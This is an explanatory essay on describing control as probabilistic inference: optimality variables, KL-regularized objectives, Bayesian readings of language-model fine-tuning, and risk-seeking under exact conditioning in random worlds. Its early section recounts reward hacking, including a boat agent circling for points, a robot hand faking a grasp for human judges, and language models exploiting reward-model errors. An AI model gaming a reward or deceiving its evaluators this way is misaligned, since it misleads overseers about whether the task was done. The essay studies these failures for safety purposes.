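# Does describing control as probabilistic inference change what an agent optimizes?

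## What does it mean to describe control as inference?

Control as inference expresses decision problems as probability problems. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), learns some evidence, and revises the probabilities to fit it (the posterior). In control as inference, the hypotheses are the things an agent might do, the evidence is the supposition that everything went well, and the agent acts by drawing from the posterior. Roboticists plan motions this way, and a common method of fine-tuning language models on human feedback has the same mathematical form. Some researchers also expect agents built this way to be milder or safer than agents that maximize a reward.

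The approach recasts reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. A widely used tutorial, Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes its components. At each moment, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The dynamics, a rule that may involve chance, then determine the next state. A policy gives a probability to each available action in every state, and a trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the ordinary aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For language models, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use a simpler setup in which a whole text is one action and is scored once.

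### Rewards and what they stand in for

Designers supply the reward by writing a formula or by training a model on human judgements, and it seldom matches exactly what they care about. The proxy reward is the reward the agent receives or has learned. The true value is how good the outcome is by the designers' own standard.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the dungeon game NetHack to explain why designers often have little choice but to use a proxy. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent learns nothing if only wins are rewarded, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. In other cases, such as keeping a suitably polite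 tone in conversation, nobody can specify the goal precisely.

Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy reward in ways that lower the true value or fail to improve it. The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, where players also score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Reward hacking can also happen when humans judge the results. Dharna and colleagues recount another experiment, in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to hold it.

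Under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues (2022), which the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows, a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward. A reward function can therefore be hackable even if no agent has yet exploited it. The same concern applies directly to planning by inference. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) call a robot that plans against a learned reward "an optimizer pointed at a proxy". The planner they study weights its options by the exponential formula below.

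### The optimality variable

The construction starts from a base distribution, which is the distribution over actions, plans or texts before reward enters. In Levine's tutorial, the base distribution makes every action equally likely. In *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, Honda (2025) describes it as the controller's default behaviour, which may encode a motor's limits or a previously trained policy. For Korbak and colleagues, it is the language model before fine-tuning.

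To this the construction adds an invented yes/no event, the optimality variable. Its probability of coming out "yes" is proportional to exp(reward / β), where β, the temperature, sets how much the reward counts. Nobody ever observes this event. Honda calls it a "virtual binary variable", and its only job is to serve as evidence. The agent supposes that it came out "yes" and applies Bayes' rule, which gives

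posterior(action) = base(action) × exp(reward(action) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior policy, and statisticians call the operation exponential tilting.

A delivery robot can keep to the pavement or cut across a lawn. Its base distribution, copied from past deliveries, gives the pavement 90 percent and the lawn 10 percent. The reward counts only speed, with −2 for the pavement and 0 for the lawn. With β = 1, the optimality variable is "yes" with probability exp(−2), about 0.135, on the pavement and probability 1 on the lawn. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.122 and 0.100, and dividing each by their sum gives the pavement 55 percent and the lawn 45 percent. If the robot's owner would rather have a late parcel than a ruined lawn, speed is a proxy reward, and "yes" means only that the delivery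 went well as measured by speed.

The temperature changes the split considerably. At β = 4 the lawn gets about 15 percent, close to its base share, and at β = 0.5 it gets 86 percent. Levine points out that one can always fold the temperature into the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Knowing that an agent runs "at temperature 1" is therefore of little use without knowing the scale of the reward.

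Decisions with several steps need one optimality variable per step, and the agent assumes that all of them are "yes". Levine shows that this assumption multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. When actions have predictable results and all actions start out equally likely, the trajectory with the highest reward becomes the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their reward drops. To get a policy, an algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action the probability that every step from there on is optimal. Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into probabilities for the next action.

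Two technical choices in this recipe matter later. The first is the exponential. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles", picked so that the posterior matches a form of reinforcement learning that researchers already used. One alternative is threshold conditioning, which discards the options that fall short of a fixed threshold and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Honda mentions a planning method that uses a threshold, and Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise talk as before. The second choice concerns the size of the reward. A probability cannot exceed one, so exp(reward / β) is a literal probability only if the reward is never positive. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting it solves the problem without changing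 the posterior (rewards of 0 and 2 would have given the robot the same split). Levine also allows the exponential to be a weight rather than a probability, in which case the optimality variable drops out of the model.

The usual measure of how far the posterior has moved from the base distribution is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each outcome one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. For the robot at β = 1 this comes to

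0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.90) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.10) ≈ 0.41 nats

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A robot that kept its old habits would score zero, and one that always crossed the lawn would score ln 10, about 2.3. If a new policy gives any probability to an action that the base distribution rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite. Order matters too: measuring from the base distribution to the posterior gives 0.29 instead of 0.41. Subtracting β times this divergence from the expected reward produces the KL-regularized objective, which engineers commonly use to fine-tune language models.

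The idea is older than its current name. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating hidden states also solves a simple class of control problems. Emanuel Todorov identified a wider class of problems that inference can solve in 2006, a year after Hilbert Kappen began a parallel line of work in continuous time. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) then rewrote Todorov's problems as minimizing a KL divergence. Marc Toussaint and colleagues introduced message-passing algorithms for planning, and Brian Ziebart worked on the reverse problem of inferring people's rewards from their behaviour. Levine's 2018 tutorial organized this work around the optimality variable. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) does without that variable, instead treating the whole policy as the unknown and letting its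 expected return set its probability directly.

### What "changes what the agent optimizes" could mean

The phrase could mean that the agent has a different objective. An objective gives every policy a score, and a real change of objective alters which policy scores best. A robot maximizes expected reward by always crossing the lawn, but under the posterior at β = 1 it crosses less than half the time, so the posterior does not maximize expected reward. Whether the objective has changed, however, depends on which agent we use for comparison. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the posterior is the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective. The Bayesian agent therefore has the same goal as a reinforcement learner whose objective already includes a KL penalty.

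Describing control as inference could also mean using a different algorithm for an unchanged objective. Researchers have borrowed many methods from statistics. *Follow the Winners* (2026) lists particle filters for planning, expectation-maximization for improving policies, and variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to one that is hard to compute. Rawat shows how several familiar learning algorithms arise as different approximations within one probabilistic model. Korbak and colleagues separate the objective from the algorithm. They argue that defining the desired distribution is a modelling problem and producing samples from it is an inference problem. To produce those samples, an engineer may retrain a language model towards the target distribution, or leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable outputs. The system can fail because the target misstates what people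 want, which a better algorithm would not fix, or because the algorithm approximates the target badly.

Finally, it could mean only describing the same behaviour in a different way. Korbak and colleagues use the word "redescription" for the reverse case, in which the reinforcement-learning account of KL-regularized fine-tuning merely redescribes a Bayesian update. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes a similar claim about active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to avoid surprise. It claims that any reinforcement learner that meets its assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. A different description can still be useful. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals and beliefs, as an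 increasingly useful way to predict what AI agents will do. A new description may also lead engineers to build something different, but by itself it doesn't change the probability of any action, including harmful ones.

### Why people expect safety from it

Four reasons recur among those who expect inference-based agents to be safer.

- The agent randomizes instead of going to extremes: Korbak and colleagues contrast it with plain reward maximization, which drives a language model towards producing only its top-scoring text.
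- It stays near ordinary behaviour, because every departure from the base distribution costs something, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) favours such a penalty where designers do not want to "unboundedly maximize the reward".
- It predicts instead of wanting, which is the hope behind the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a system that only computes probabilities for answers, and behind the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a predictor can forecast what agents do without being one.
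- It avoids surprise, a tendency that Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, regards as a "natural" form of risk aversion and sets against the reward hacking of reinforcement learners.

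## What objective does the posterior policy maximize?

The posterior policy scores higher on the KL-regularized objective than any other policy. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't use the optimality variable. The same algebra also shows that the inference description rules out little by itself.

### A single choice

Take the formula for the posterior and write the logarithm of both sides:

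ln posterior(x) = ln base(x) + reward(x) / β − ln Z

Solving for the reward gives

reward(x) = β ln(posterior(x) / base(x)) + β ln Z

for every option x that the base distribution allows. Now suppose the agent follows some arbitrary policy. Average both sides using that policy's probabilities, then subtract β × KL(policy, base), which is β times the average of ln(policy(x) / base(x)). The base probabilities cancel on the right, leaving

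expected reward − β × KL(policy, base) = β ln Z − β × KL(policy, posterior)

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) gives the identity in this form, with 1/α in place of β. The left side is the objective. On the right, β ln Z is the same for every policy, because Z depends only on the base distribution, the reward and the temperature. The objective therefore increases only when the policy moves closer to the posterior.

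A KL divergence is never negative because ln t never exceeds t − 1. The average of ln(posterior / policy) therefore cannot exceed the average of (posterior / policy) − 1, which is at most zero. The two averages are equal only if the policy and the posterior agree on every option, so the posterior is the unique maximizer. Its score is β ln Z.

For the delivery robot at β = 1, Z is 0.222 and β ln Z is −1.51. Four policies compare as follows.

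| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base | Score | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pavement | −2.00 | 0.11 | −2.11 | 0.60 |
| Old habits (lawn 10%) | −1.80 | 0 | −1.80 | 0.29 |
| Posterior (lawn 45%) | −1.10 | 0.41 | −1.51 | 0 |
| Always lawn | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0.80 |

In each row, the score equals −1.51 minus the last column, apart from rounding. The robot that collects the most reward has the lowest score, because under this objective the penalty for abandoning its habits is larger than the gain from its speed.

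The identity also explains why the best policy randomizes. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the objective as the expectation of a modified reward, reward(x) + β ln(base(x) / policy(x)). The second term falls as the agent chooses an option more often. At the posterior, the pavement and the lawn each have a modified reward of −1.51, so the robot gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other. With an ordinary reward function, an action's value doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

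### Plans with several steps

The argument never used the fact that x was a single action. If actions have predictable results and the starting state is fixed, a sequence of actions determines the whole trajectory, so x can stand for a trajectory and the reward for its total. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the KL penalty therefore splits into a separate charge at each step. The agent maximizes the expected total, over all steps, of

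reward − β × KL(policy, base)

with the divergence taken between the two distributions over actions in the current state.

Levine derives the same result in the opposite direction, assuming a base distribution that makes all actions equally likely. He starts with the divergence between a policy's distribution over trajectories and the posterior distribution. The dynamics terms appear in both and cancel, leaving only rewards and action probabilities. They cancel only when the dynamics are deterministic, because in a stochastic environment conditioning on success also makes lucky outcomes more likely.

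The algorithm that works backwards from the last step amounts to giving each state a "soft value":

V(state) = β ln Σ base(action) × exp((reward + V(next state)) / β)

where the sum runs over the available actions and V is zero once the task ends. Each action then gets the probability

base(action) × exp((reward + V(next state) − V(state)) / β)

The value is called soft because it is close to the value of the best action when rewards are large compared with β, and otherwise also gives the other actions some weight.

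Suppose that a flowerbed lies at the far end of the lawn. Out of habit, the robot steers around it 80 percent of the time, for a reward of −1, and drives through it 20 percent of the time, for a reward of 0. At β = 1, the soft value of standing before the flowerbed is ln(0.8 × exp(−1) + 0.2), or about −0.70, which is between the best available reward of 0 and the habitual average of −0.8. Because crossing the lawn now leads to this state, its probability drops from 45 to 29 percent. Once on the lawn, the robot drives through the flowerbed 40 percent of the time. Weighting the habitual probability of each complete route by the exponential of its total reward gives the same result: 71 percent for the pavement, 17 percent for the lawn with a detour, and 12 percent for the lawn and the flowerbed.

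### Entropy and the choice of base

Researchers often write the objective with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The entropy of a policy measures its randomness: it is the average of −ln policy(x), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and ln N when it spreads its choices evenly over N actions. If the base distribution is uniform, every base probability is 1/N, and

KL(policy, uniform) = ln N − entropy(policy)

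With a uniform base policy, the objective becomes expected reward plus β times entropy, minus a term that depends only on the number of available actions. This is maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the form that Levine's tutorial derives. If every state has the same number of actions, the subtracted term is constant and doesn't affect any choice. If the number varies, dropping the term can change how plans rank. With the uniform base, the delivery robot would cross the lawn 88 percent of the time instead of 45 percent.

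Levine notes that the uniform base costs no generality, because a designer can move any other base distribution into the reward. The algebra takes one line:

base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) = exp((reward(x) + β ln base(x)) / β)

At β = 1, the robot with its old habits and rewards of −2 for the pavement and 0 for the lawn behaves exactly like a robot with no habits and rewards of −2.11 and −2.30. The second robot's rewards slightly favor the pavement. An observer who saw only that the robot crosses the lawn 45 percent of the time could not tell whether it had cautious habits and rewards that favored speed, or no habits and rewards that slightly favored the pavement.

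This exchange preserves behavior exactly only if the temperature stays the same. If an engineer lowers the temperature β to 0.5, the robot with habits crosses the lawn more often than before, 86 percent of the time, while the robot without habits, keeping its new rewards, crosses less often, 40 percent of the time. So the split between base and reward doesn't affect how an agent behaves at a given temperature, but it does affect how that behavior changes when someone changes the temperature.

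The split also affects training, because a learning algorithm may never reach the optimum. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines fine-tuning language models on human feedback with an entropy bonus but no reference model to keep them close to. This method struggled online, where the model learns from text it generates during training, even though SimPO, which also uses no reference model, succeeds on preference data collected beforehand. In simulated robot control, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, penalize a learned policy for departing from a planner's action distribution. Dropping the penalty leaves pure value maximization, while a very strong penalty makes the policy copy the planner. Policies trained with intermediate penalties learned faster and performed better than those at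 either extreme, and succeeded in some environments where both extremes failed.

### Any policy can be a posterior

Reading the identity backwards gives a more awkward result. Pick any policy that gives some probability to every option the base allows, and none to the rest. Then define

reward(x) = β ln(policy(x) / base(x))

At any positive temperature β, multiplying the base policy by exp(reward / β) returns the chosen policy exactly, with Z = 1. For example, if a robot ruins the lawn on 99 percent of its trips, its policy is the posterior policy for a reward of 2.29 on the lawn and −4.50 on the pavement, with β = 1 and the same cautious base policy as before. Subtracting 2.29 from both rewards makes their exponentials valid probabilities for an optimality variable. If the designer also allows a reward of minus infinity, the policy of always crossing the lawn is a posterior policy too.

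Reward maximization has a similar weakness, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal, but the policies then all tie. For a single choice, a policy can be the unique maximizer of expected reward only if it always picks the same option. The KL-regularized objective is more permissive in this respect, because it can make any mixture of the allowed options the unique best policy. From the fact that an agent "acts by inference", we can conclude only that it never does what its base distribution excludes. A language model's base distribution excludes very little, because these models normally give every possible next token a nonzero probability.

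The description makes testable predictions when the reward, the base and the temperature are fixed independently of the behaviour to be explained. If the rewards are −2 and 0 and β is 1, conditioning must multiply the odds of crossing the lawn by exp(2), about 7.4, whatever the habits were. Odds of one to nine become 0.82 to one, and even odds become 7.4 to one. An engineer could check this by giving the same reward to robots with different habits. Any claim that an inference-based agent is mild also needs to specify that agent's reward, base and temperature independently.

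### The Bayesian reading of language-model training

Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same identity. They call it distribution collapse when a language model fine-tuned on reward alone ends up producing only its top-scoring text. Earlier experiments had found milder versions, with less fluent and more repetitive output, in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code.

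They argue that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would help, because the optimum itself is the problem. Even if one text were the best, they would not want a model that could write only that text. They admit that for a task like translation one may care only about the single best output, but they see reasons to keep the distribution there too. The spread of a model's answers shows how uncertain it is, and its most probable output is often poor, while methods that compare many samples do better.

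The KL penalty prevents the collapse, and the Bayesian reading explains where it comes from. If rewards are never positive, Z is the probability that the optimality variable comes out "yes" when the agent follows the base distribution, 22 percent for the robot. At β = 1 the identity then reads

score = ln P(yes) − KL(policy, posterior)

so the score never exceeds the logarithm of the probability of the evidence. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and variational inference works by raising it. The KL penalty appears automatically once one sets out to approximate the posterior. An engineer who starts from reward maximization has to add it by hand.

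The approximation matters because there may be no setting of a network's weights that reproduces the posterior over texts exactly, which is why they separate modelling from inference. In later forum comments in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, Korbak called modelling the more neglected half, since researchers rarely even write down the target distribution. He expected inference to progress anyway because it is a generic problem that interests people far outside AI alignment.

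They argue against reinforcement learning as a framework by citing what they call a double dissociation: reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence penalty, while minimizing a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second is Generative Distributional Control, which performs comparably to KL-regularized fine-tuning. It minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the policy. This means averaging over samples from the target instead of the policy's own outputs, so it does not amount to maximizing an expected reward. They conclude that the KL-regularized method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

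The argument shows that fine-tuning benefits from a target that keeps some of the original distribution, which is a narrower claim than the conclusion suggests. The KL-regularized target still contains exp(reward / β), so a mistake in the reward enters the target whichever direction of the divergence one uses. If the network could represent the posterior exactly, both directions would have the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a reward model is always a proxy, and that language models can learn to exploit its errors.

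They also note that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain why, during training, expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If rewards under the base distribution are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting by exp(reward / β) raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This is only a partial explanation, because it describes a series of finished posteriors at falling temperatures, and a half-trained model need not match any of them.

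How well real training fits this picture is also disputed. Engineers can limit how far a model moves from its base without an explicit KL penalty, either by stopping early or by using an algorithm that takes small steps, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Conditioning Predictive Models* doubts that the formal result covers either method, though it regards such limiting results as only suggestive of practice. Korbak replied to a similar point that these methods impose an implicit KL penalty and "still can be seen as updating a prior". The identity supports this interpretation only when the penalty is explicit. A model that has moved a short distance from its base is some posterior, as any model with the right support is, but it is not guaranteed to be the posterior for the reward its designers wrote down.

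The temperature β is not always constant either. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, course material on learning from human feedback, describes how the first work to apply the method to language models adjusted β during training. A controller compared the current divergence with a chosen target and raised or lowered β by up to 2 percent per update, so the posterior that the model was approaching changed too. The lecture also shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned from automatically checkable rewards with β set to zero. The reward climbed steadily while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. When β is zero, the objective is simply expected reward and does not correspond to a posterior.

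### Should the best policy be random?

In an online discussion of the argument, one reader accepted the distinction between modelling and inference but not the complaint about collapse. The reader argued that the optimal action is not random, so training should often aim for a zero-entropy policy, which always gives the output that looks best given the model's beliefs. Sampling several different answers can be useful, but then variety should be part of the reward. A reward for solving the problem given that all earlier tries failed would favour a new attempt each time, without any penalty for leaving the original distribution. The reader saw staying close to web text as a substitute for a better statement of what people want.

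Another reader defended the KL penalty for two other reasons. If people can never give good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, then staying near existing data gives some protection against optimizing for bad feedback. And if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, the penalty lets one treat the feedback as conditioning the model's original predictions.

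Korbak's own answer was similar. He wrote that a perfect reward model may be an unrealistic assumption, and that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences. The reward model would then need to judge only texts like those, because the prior would already favor them.

Korbak conceded more when a reader asked about models that send queries to a search engine or talk with people. In those settings, a policy is a set of distributions over actions, one for each situation, and reward maximization collapses each distribution to the single best action. "Arguably, that's what you want in RL," he wrote. He attributed the remaining disagreement to the philosophical question of whether one wants a language model to be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, closeness to the original distribution might have only instrumental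 value.

The dispute is about how far to trust the reward. Someone who knew that the reward was exactly right, and cared about nothing else, would have no reason to accept the posterior's randomness, which lowers the delivery robot's expected reward by 1.10. The argument for the base distribution is strongest when that distribution carries information about the true value that the reward misses. The robot's tendency to avoid lawns, copied from past deliveries, is an example. But the identity would also hold if the robot had copied a habit of driving through flowerbeds, so it doesn't show that the base distribution carries such information.

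### When the update is literally Bayesian

Ortega asks what follows if we take the Bayesian language literally. He fixes one joint distribution over actions, contexts and signals, and requires the optimized policy to equal that distribution's conditional probability of the action given the context and the signal. KL-regularized optimization does not guarantee this. In general it produces "posterior-like" updates, which have the right exponential form but don't come from a single probability model.

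The first fixes the form of the incentive. For every action,

ln(P(action | context, signal) / P(action | context)) = (reward + value after the action − value before it) / β

The left side is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly the signal counts for or against that action. Whatever moves the agent away from its baseline must therefore equal the evidence the signal carries. Ortega remarks that the payoffs of such an agent are informational. Unlike payoffs in standard theories of rational choice, they cannot vary independently of the agent's beliefs.

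The exponentials of these log-ratios must also average to one under the baseline probabilities, in every context and for every signal. The reward β ln(policy / base) from the "any policy" construction meets this normalization condition because dividing it by β gives the same log-ratio.

An observer can also infer rewards from behaviour only up to a baseline, because adding the same number to every reward in a context doesn't change any probability. If the temperature were known to be 1, someone watching the robot could work out that the lawn's reward is 2 higher than the pavement's, but not whether the two rewards are −2 and 0 or −102 and −100.

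Ortega's last constraint comes from requiring that the value of a situation depend on what is known, not on the order in which it was learned. Learning the signal then changes the probability of the action by the same factor as learning the action changes the probability of the signal. For example, a "yes" raises the probability that the robot takes the lawn from 10 to 45 percent, a factor of 4.5. Learning that the robot took the lawn raises the probability of "yes" from 22 to 100 percent, also a factor of 4.5. A designer may choose the rewards freely for one direction of updating, but that choice determines the compatible rewards for the other.

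The robot's optimality variable passes these tests because its rewards are never positive and the robot makes only one decision, so its route and the "yes" have a proper joint distribution. Other versions fail. If the exponential is only a weight, as Levine allows, there is no event with a probability to condition on. The policies for different reward functions can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the only possible signals are "hurry", after which the robot crosses the lawn 45 percent of the time, and "be careful", after which it crosses 20 percent of the time. Each policy is a posterior on its own, but they cannot both be posteriors in one model with a 10 percent baseline, because the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each signal, must average to the baseline, and any average of 45 and 20 is at least 20.

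The averaging rule also shows why the single "yes" is artificial. If "yes" were a real message that arrived on 22 percent of days, the robot would cross the lawn on 45 percent of those days and never on the others, so its overall rate would stay at 10 percent. A control-as-inference robot supposes "yes" every morning, so it crosses on 45 percent of all days, though nothing it has observed accounts for the change. Even the 22 percent is arbitrary, since lowering both rewards by 1 would cut it to 8 percent without changing the robot's behaviour.

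Literal conditioning would not make the robot harmless either. If some real event happened on every trip across the lawn and on about one in nine hundred trips along the pavement, a robot that conditioned on that event would cross the lawn 99 percent of the time.

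## What changes when the world is random or partly unknown?

In a deterministic world, conditioning on success can change only what the agent does, because its actions determine everything else. In a random world, conditioning on success also makes favorable random outcomes more probable, so the agent plans as if it could partly control chance. Describing control as inference therefore changes the objective, usually for the worse.

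### Planning on good luck

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 1 percent and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is −9.8. If we subtract 10 from every reward so that the exponentials are probabilities, then at β = 1 the safe action produces a "yes" with probability exp(−9), or about one in 8,100. The gamble produces a "yes" about one time in a hundred, because a win always produces one and a loss almost never does. A "yes" is therefore 81 times as likely after the gamble. An agent whose base distribution favours neither action will gamble 98.8 percent of the time and lose 99 percent of its gambles.

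The use of Bayes' rule is correct. Most agents that did well had gambled and won. But this doesn't help an agent that has yet to choose, because choosing to gamble does not ensure a win.

In plans with several steps, the optimism enters through the backward calculation. The probability of "yes" at every step from now on is exp(reward / β) times the average, over the possible next states, of exp(V(next state) / β). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the value of an action:

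Q(action) = reward + β ln E[exp(V(next state) / β)]

An ordinary planner would instead use

Q(action) = reward + E[V(next state)]

The two formulas agree when only one next state is possible. Otherwise the first is never lower than the second. If β is large compared with the spread of the outcomes, the first is higher by roughly the variance of V divided by 2β. As β shrinks, the first formula's value moves toward that of the best outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Under this formula, the gamble's value is about −9.4 at β = 10 and 5.4 at β = 1, and it tends to 10 as β goes to zero. Levine warns that an agent using the first formula may take extremely risky actions if they have some chance of a high reward.

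The figure of 5.4 follows from the identity behind the KL-regularized objective. β ln E[exp(V / β)] is the highest score an agent can get if it may replace the real probabilities of the next state with invented ones, with a penalty of β per nat of divergence. Treating a 1 percent chance of winning as a certainty gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so at β = 1 the score is 10 − 4.6 = 5.4. At lower temperatures, the penalty for the same divergence is smaller.

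*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) interprets the optimality variable as survival. At each step the agent drops out with probability 1 − exp(reward / β), so conditioning on optimality at every step means keeping only the runs in which it never drops out. In a long task such runs are rare. An agent that faces a 1 percent risk at each of 1,000 steps survives about four times in 100,000. Among the surviving runs, each next state appears in proportion to its real probability times the chance of surviving from there on. Physicists who study rare events want these altered dynamics because they generate the rare runs directly. An agent in the real world cannot adopt them, so Arriojas and colleagues distinguish the problem where the agent controls the dynamics from the one where it controls only its policy.

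### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by restricting the agent to trajectory distributions that keep the real dynamics and starting conditions, so it can vary only its policy. The agent still looks for the distribution closest to the posterior, but only among these. The dynamics terms then cancel from the divergence, as they do in a deterministic world, and the agent again maximizes the expected total of reward − β × KL(policy, base). The value of an action becomes reward + E[V(next state)], and the gamble is worth −9.8 at every temperature.

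With a base distribution that favours neither action, the agent gambles this often:

| Temperature β | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 47% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At high temperatures the difference hardly matters. Below about β = 4, lowering the temperature makes the first agent gamble more and the second gamble less.

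The repaired policy is no longer an exact posterior. With the shifted rewards and β = 1, the log probability of "yes" is −5.3, but the best score any policy can reach is −9.7. The 4.4-nat gap reflects luck that no policy can control. Levine identifies the procedure as a form of variational inference, but calls it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the usual graphical-model approach. So in a random world, only the unrepaired agent acts on the assumption that it will succeed. The repaired agent maximizes a KL-regularized expected reward, using inference to approximate a posterior it cannot match exactly.

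*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) places both versions in one family by using separate penalties for moving the policy away from the base distribution and for moving the imagined dynamics away from the real ones. Weighting the two penalties equally gives exact conditioning, and forbidding any change to the dynamics gives Levine's repair. Reversing the sign of the second penalty makes the agent cautious, because it then plans for unfavourable dynamics. With a weight of 1 on that reversed penalty, the gamble's value falls to −9.99. In a deterministic world all these agents coincide, because each action has only one possible outcome, so the imagined dynamics cannot differ from the real ones.

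Their analysis also shows why an engineer might want to keep the optimistic version. When the two charges are equal, the backward calculation becomes linear in exp(V / β). One can then estimate the value of a state without a backward pass, by simulating the base policy many times and averaging the exponentials of the total rewards. One can also solve a new task by mixing the solutions of old ones, if the exponential of its final reward is a weighted sum of the exponentials of theirs. Bhole and colleagues find that these shortcuts, which make inference attractive, depend on the equal charges, so in a random world they come with risk-seeking.

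### Asking for a high score

The same problem arises when the evidence is a real event in recorded data. The return of a run is its total reward. Methods such as Decision Transformer train a network on recorded runs to predict each action from the current state and the return that followed. To use the network, an engineer enters a high return and lets the agent take the actions that the network predicts. With unlimited data, the resulting policy is

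policy(action | return) = base(action) × P(return | action) / P(return)

where the base distribution is whatever policy produced the recordings. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), derives this from Bayes' rule, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with several returns at once.

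*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If an engineer asks for a return of 1, the policy imitates every run that returned 1, and a third of those runs came from the bad gamble. The policy therefore averages −0.17, although a sure 1 was available. More recordings would not help, because selecting runs that returned 1 excludes those in which the gamble failed.

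A little randomness is enough to cause this. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first action always pays 0.99, and the second pays 1 with probability 1 percent and otherwise nothing. Asking for 1 makes the agent choose the second action every time, since the first never pays exactly 1. Asking for 0.99 would solve the problem, but in another of their examples no request does. The good action pays 1 with probability 99 percent and the bad action pays 1 with probability 1 percent, but the recorded agent chose the good action only 1 percent of the time. Half of the successful runs therefore come from each action, so the new policy takes the good action half the time and succeeds half the time, whereas always taking it would succeed 99 percent of the time.

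They also prove a guarantee. If each step departs from deterministic behaviour with probability at most ε, a share of at least α of the recorded runs achieve the requested return, and the engineer lowers the request as rewards come in, then the policy falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps. A small ε is not enough if the requested return is rare, and a return that only luck can produce will often be rare.

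Paster and colleagues find that asking for an outcome reliably produces it exactly when learning that the outcome occurred does not change the predicted probabilities of the next state, given the states and actions so far. Levine's repair imposes this condition by hand. ESPER, the method Paster and colleagues propose, tries to learn it from data. It sorts the recorded runs into clusters so that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help predict the world's random moves, then labels each run with its cluster's average return and conditions on that average. In the three-action problem, ESPER earned the full 1.0, while the best return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81 percent of games and the return-conditioned agent won 57 percent. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 percent of them made no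 difference. However, ESPER has to learn a reasonably good model of the world's dynamics, and its clustering may fail where it cannot learn one.

### Which kind of inference is planning?

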